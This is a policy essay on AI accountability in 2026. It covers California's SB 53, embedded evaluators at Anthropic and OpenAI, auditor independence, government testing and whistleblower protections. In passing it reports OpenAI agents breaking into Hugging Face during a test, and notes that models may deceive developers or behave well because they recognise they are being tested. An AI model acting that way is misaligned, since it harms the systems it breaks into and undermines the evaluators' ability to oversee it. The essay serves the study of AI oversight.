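Only the European fine is large enough to matter much to a leading company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $128,000 a minute, enough to cover California's maximum fine in about eight minutes. At the same rate, a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A lawsuit from California would also bring bad publicity, which may deter a company more than the state's fine does.

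Companies can still keep secrets under these laws. In California, a company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The state's public records law doesn't cover the reports that officials receive, so journalists can't request them.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in happened during a test, and nobody was physically hurt.

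*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a 2025 press release by Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, described the approach as "trust, but verify", but so far there is little verification. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, ordered new safety rules in September 2026 after the summer's incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on November 18.

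For now, California companies can decline an audit. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that a new law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. If someone sues over harm from AI, a court can take the audit into account. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence starting in 2029.

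### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model in its final form, shortly before release, which is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

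Testers also needed permission to report what they found. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts made results from unreleased models confidential.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR what it called employee-like access. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sizov (2026) quotes the main terms on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR can say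 publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The detailed terms differ from one assessor to another:

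| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
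| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the redactions were justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain these limits an essential part of the deal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report every request for access that OpenAI declines. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also get the full findings, so OpenAI's managers can't hide them from everyone.

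Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

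Apollo also can't publish something an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours but gives it some control over the most informal and perhaps most revealing evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's work looked much like ordinary contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

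### What METR found, and what it couldn't show

An outside reviewer with deep access can correct a misleading public statement. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR could also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

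METR then did its own study and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

The public can't check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it described in its October announcement. Anthropic said the redactions removed material that could help other developers move faster.

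Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a reply titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by December 11.

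Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reason for the redactions justifies keeping training secrets from rival companies, but not from a committee of MPs, who aren't building a model. Leaks are a risk, but a few members could read the report at Anthropic's office without taking a copy.

METR's conclusion is worth much more than an unsupported claim by Anthropic, because METR saw the evidence and could have disagreed. But readers of this report have to trust METR, while readers of an academic paper can examine the evidence themselves.

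### Can an auditor be independent?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to trust an audit. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. By level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

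In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing audits had reached level 1. They recommended level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies, and thought levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. METR's position at Anthropic looks close to level 2, while OpenAI's pilots seem too narrow to qualify. Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing, but the proposal also recommends a body to audit the auditors.

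Such a body could help with the problem of payment. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Good evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show the effect of payment alone.

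OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers in 2025, though some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to give it more access. Even an evaluator with other funding can lose its access by publishing a harsh report, and it can do little useful work without that access.

Personal ties are another problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors would face stricter rules. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

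Few independent evaluators are available, because people who understand frontier models well have often worked with the companies or studied alongside their staff. Waiting periods before people move between an auditor and a company would help. A legal right of access would help more, because an evaluator could then criticise a company without risking the access its work depends on. The EU's AI Act partly provides this by letting the AI Office demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and fine a company that refuses.

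### Testing by governments

Governments can test models without needing a company's money. The best-known government tester is the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI gave the institute deeper access than customers get, and the institute then sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI could fix the weaknesses before criminals found them, and outsiders learned about the work when the company described it.

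The institute has no legal power to require a company to submit a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. A written government answer on December 3, *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), said that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both statements can be true, but when testing is voluntary, a company can choose to be tested only when it expects to do well.

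A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licence. But the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models the same month, so companies may doubt that they can safely refuse access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

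The public can't judge how well this system works. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reason to hide test questions and working attacks, but much less reason to hide who does the testing, what counts as a failure and whether a company can appeal. Secrecy about these rules would make it hard to notice if the government treated a favoured company more gently.

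Governments can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, chairs ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. The chair of the Commons science committee called this a clear conflict (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in.

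### Whom do whistleblower laws protect?

An employee can learn about a danger long before an evaluator or official does. SB 53 forbids a company to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, and a contract can't take this protection away. But the protection has three limits:

- **Who:** it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments had narrowed the group.
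- **What:** the employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- **To whom:** the employee can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

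These limits would exclude several of the best-known critics. Jacob Coxon trained models at Anthropic, so his job may not have included assessing their dangers in the sense the law requires. Meta's research on teenagers' mental health wouldn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. That last gap becomes more important as companies bring in more outside evaluators.

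Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on what has been done about it. The channel helps when senior managers don't know about a problem, but less when they have already decided to accept it.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects nearly any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, but many risky decisions about AI are legal. Employees can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission if they think a company has misled investors. Such reports have become more useful now that Anthropic sells shares to the public, because the company has made formal statements to investors about the dangers of its technology.

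The EU's protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, its whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current employees. They can also go to the press if officials don't act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for something similar in their 2024 open letter. However, the law covers only breaches of EU rules and would be of little use to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

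None of these laws gives company researchers an academic's freedom to choose a topic or to publish an ordinary finding that makes a product look bad.

### Safety teams and inspections

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

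The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they know what controls the standards will require. They choose the auditors themselves, and the commitments are voluntary. OpenAI says its four pilots are part of meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly correct, though the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. The accord could still be useful if it makes auditing normal and gives safety staff at less careful companies a deadline to point to.

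An auditor can confirm that a safety team exists, but it is harder to find out whether anyone listens to it. The nuclear industry has more experience checking this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams watch people at work, interview them and give each plant a confidential grade, which affects the cost of the plant's insurance. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at every operating plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

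Inspectors could pick ten of an AI company's past test results that gave a reason to delay a model, then find out who saw each one, how long a decision took and what happened to the people who argued for delay. They could also survey staff anonymously and compare the answers with managers' accounts. This would show what the company rewards and punishes, which a review of written policies would mostly miss.

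Inspectors can fail too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant, and a few months earlier it had let the owner delay shutting down the reactor for an inspection that would look for this kind of damage. The Commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision. The Commission later gave safety culture a larger place in its inspections.

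AI also lacks the shared experience that nuclear inspectors rely on. Reactors change slowly and have run for decades, so inspectors know a good deal about how accidents begin. An AI company may change its models and working methods several times between annual inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, with periodic reviews of slower-moving things such as safety culture and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also suggest that an audit's findings expire once its assumptions no longer hold.

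### Public computing power

Outside experts will remain scarce if people can learn about frontier models only by working for a frontier company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university among the evaluators working inside the company. Governments are trying to rebuild academic capacity by paying for computers. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a shared national AI resource in 2024, and SB 53 includes plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, which depends on separate funding.

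Britain's Isambard-AI, a national computer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine would need about a year and a half to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which SB 53 begins to apply. No university will get a national computer to itself for that long, and the model would be out of date by the end.

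Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Researchers could use the same machine to study many open-weight models, remove their safeguards, retrain them and repeat one another's experiments. Public computing can therefore restore ordinary academic scrutiny of these models. For closed models, academics would also need access and legal protection for testing them.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers obtain data from very large platforms, including social media, to study risks to society, and a platform that refuses can face a fine. A similar rule for AI could let a university study how chatbots affect their users without first partnering with the company. The rule would need strict limits, because conversations with a chatbot can be more private than posts on social media.

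Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Universities are well placed to train evaluators and design repeatable tests. Their tests would be easier to trust if researchers registered them in advance, as medical researchers do with trials.

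### Who would learn of a dangerous ability?

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into the control systems of an electricity grid without human help. The model is three months from release. Who hears about it depends on where the tester works:

| | University | Company in 2023 | Company in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within days | The research group | The test team and its managers | The test team and its managers, and probably METR's staff if the company is Anthropic |
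| Within weeks | Other specialists, then anyone who reads the preprint | Perhaps a few outside testers bound by non-disclosure agreements | OpenAI's assessors, if the test falls within their scope |
| Before release | Everyone | Perhaps a government, if the company told it | California's emergency office, in a summary; American and British testers, if the company gives them the model |
| At release | Everyone | The public, if the company mentioned it | The public, in a summary, and the EU's AI Office in more detail |

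The university is the most open of the three but not necessarily the safest. Its researchers could publish a working attack along with the warning, and the model might be easier to steal. Nobody would have to tell the government or the grid's operators. A careful group would wait to publish until the makers of the control systems had time to fix the flaws.

For most of 2023, an American AI company could keep its safety test results to itself. It could invite outside testers, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4, but the company decided what they saw. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report such results to the government. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

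By December 2026, more people would probably hear of the danger before release. At Anthropic, METR could include it in a published assessment, subject to redactions. At OpenAI, Transluce couldn't publish anything about a model that only employees used, but its findings would go to the board's committee. If managers tried to suppress the result, the tester could report it to California's attorney general with some legal protection, because assessing such dangers was part of the job. A company could also release the information in stages, as in the disclosure ladder, by announcing the ability immediately and keeping the attack secret.

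None of the disclosure rules would require the company to warn grid operators, though it might well do so anyway. SB 53's incident deadlines wouldn't apply, because a test result isn't an incident.

The rules would work least well if the company cancelled the release as a precaution, because it would then never have to publish the report required by SB 53 or send the detailed report to the EU. California's officials might receive a short summary, but no one could make them publish it. The grid's operators might first learn of the danger when a rival company released a model with the same capability.
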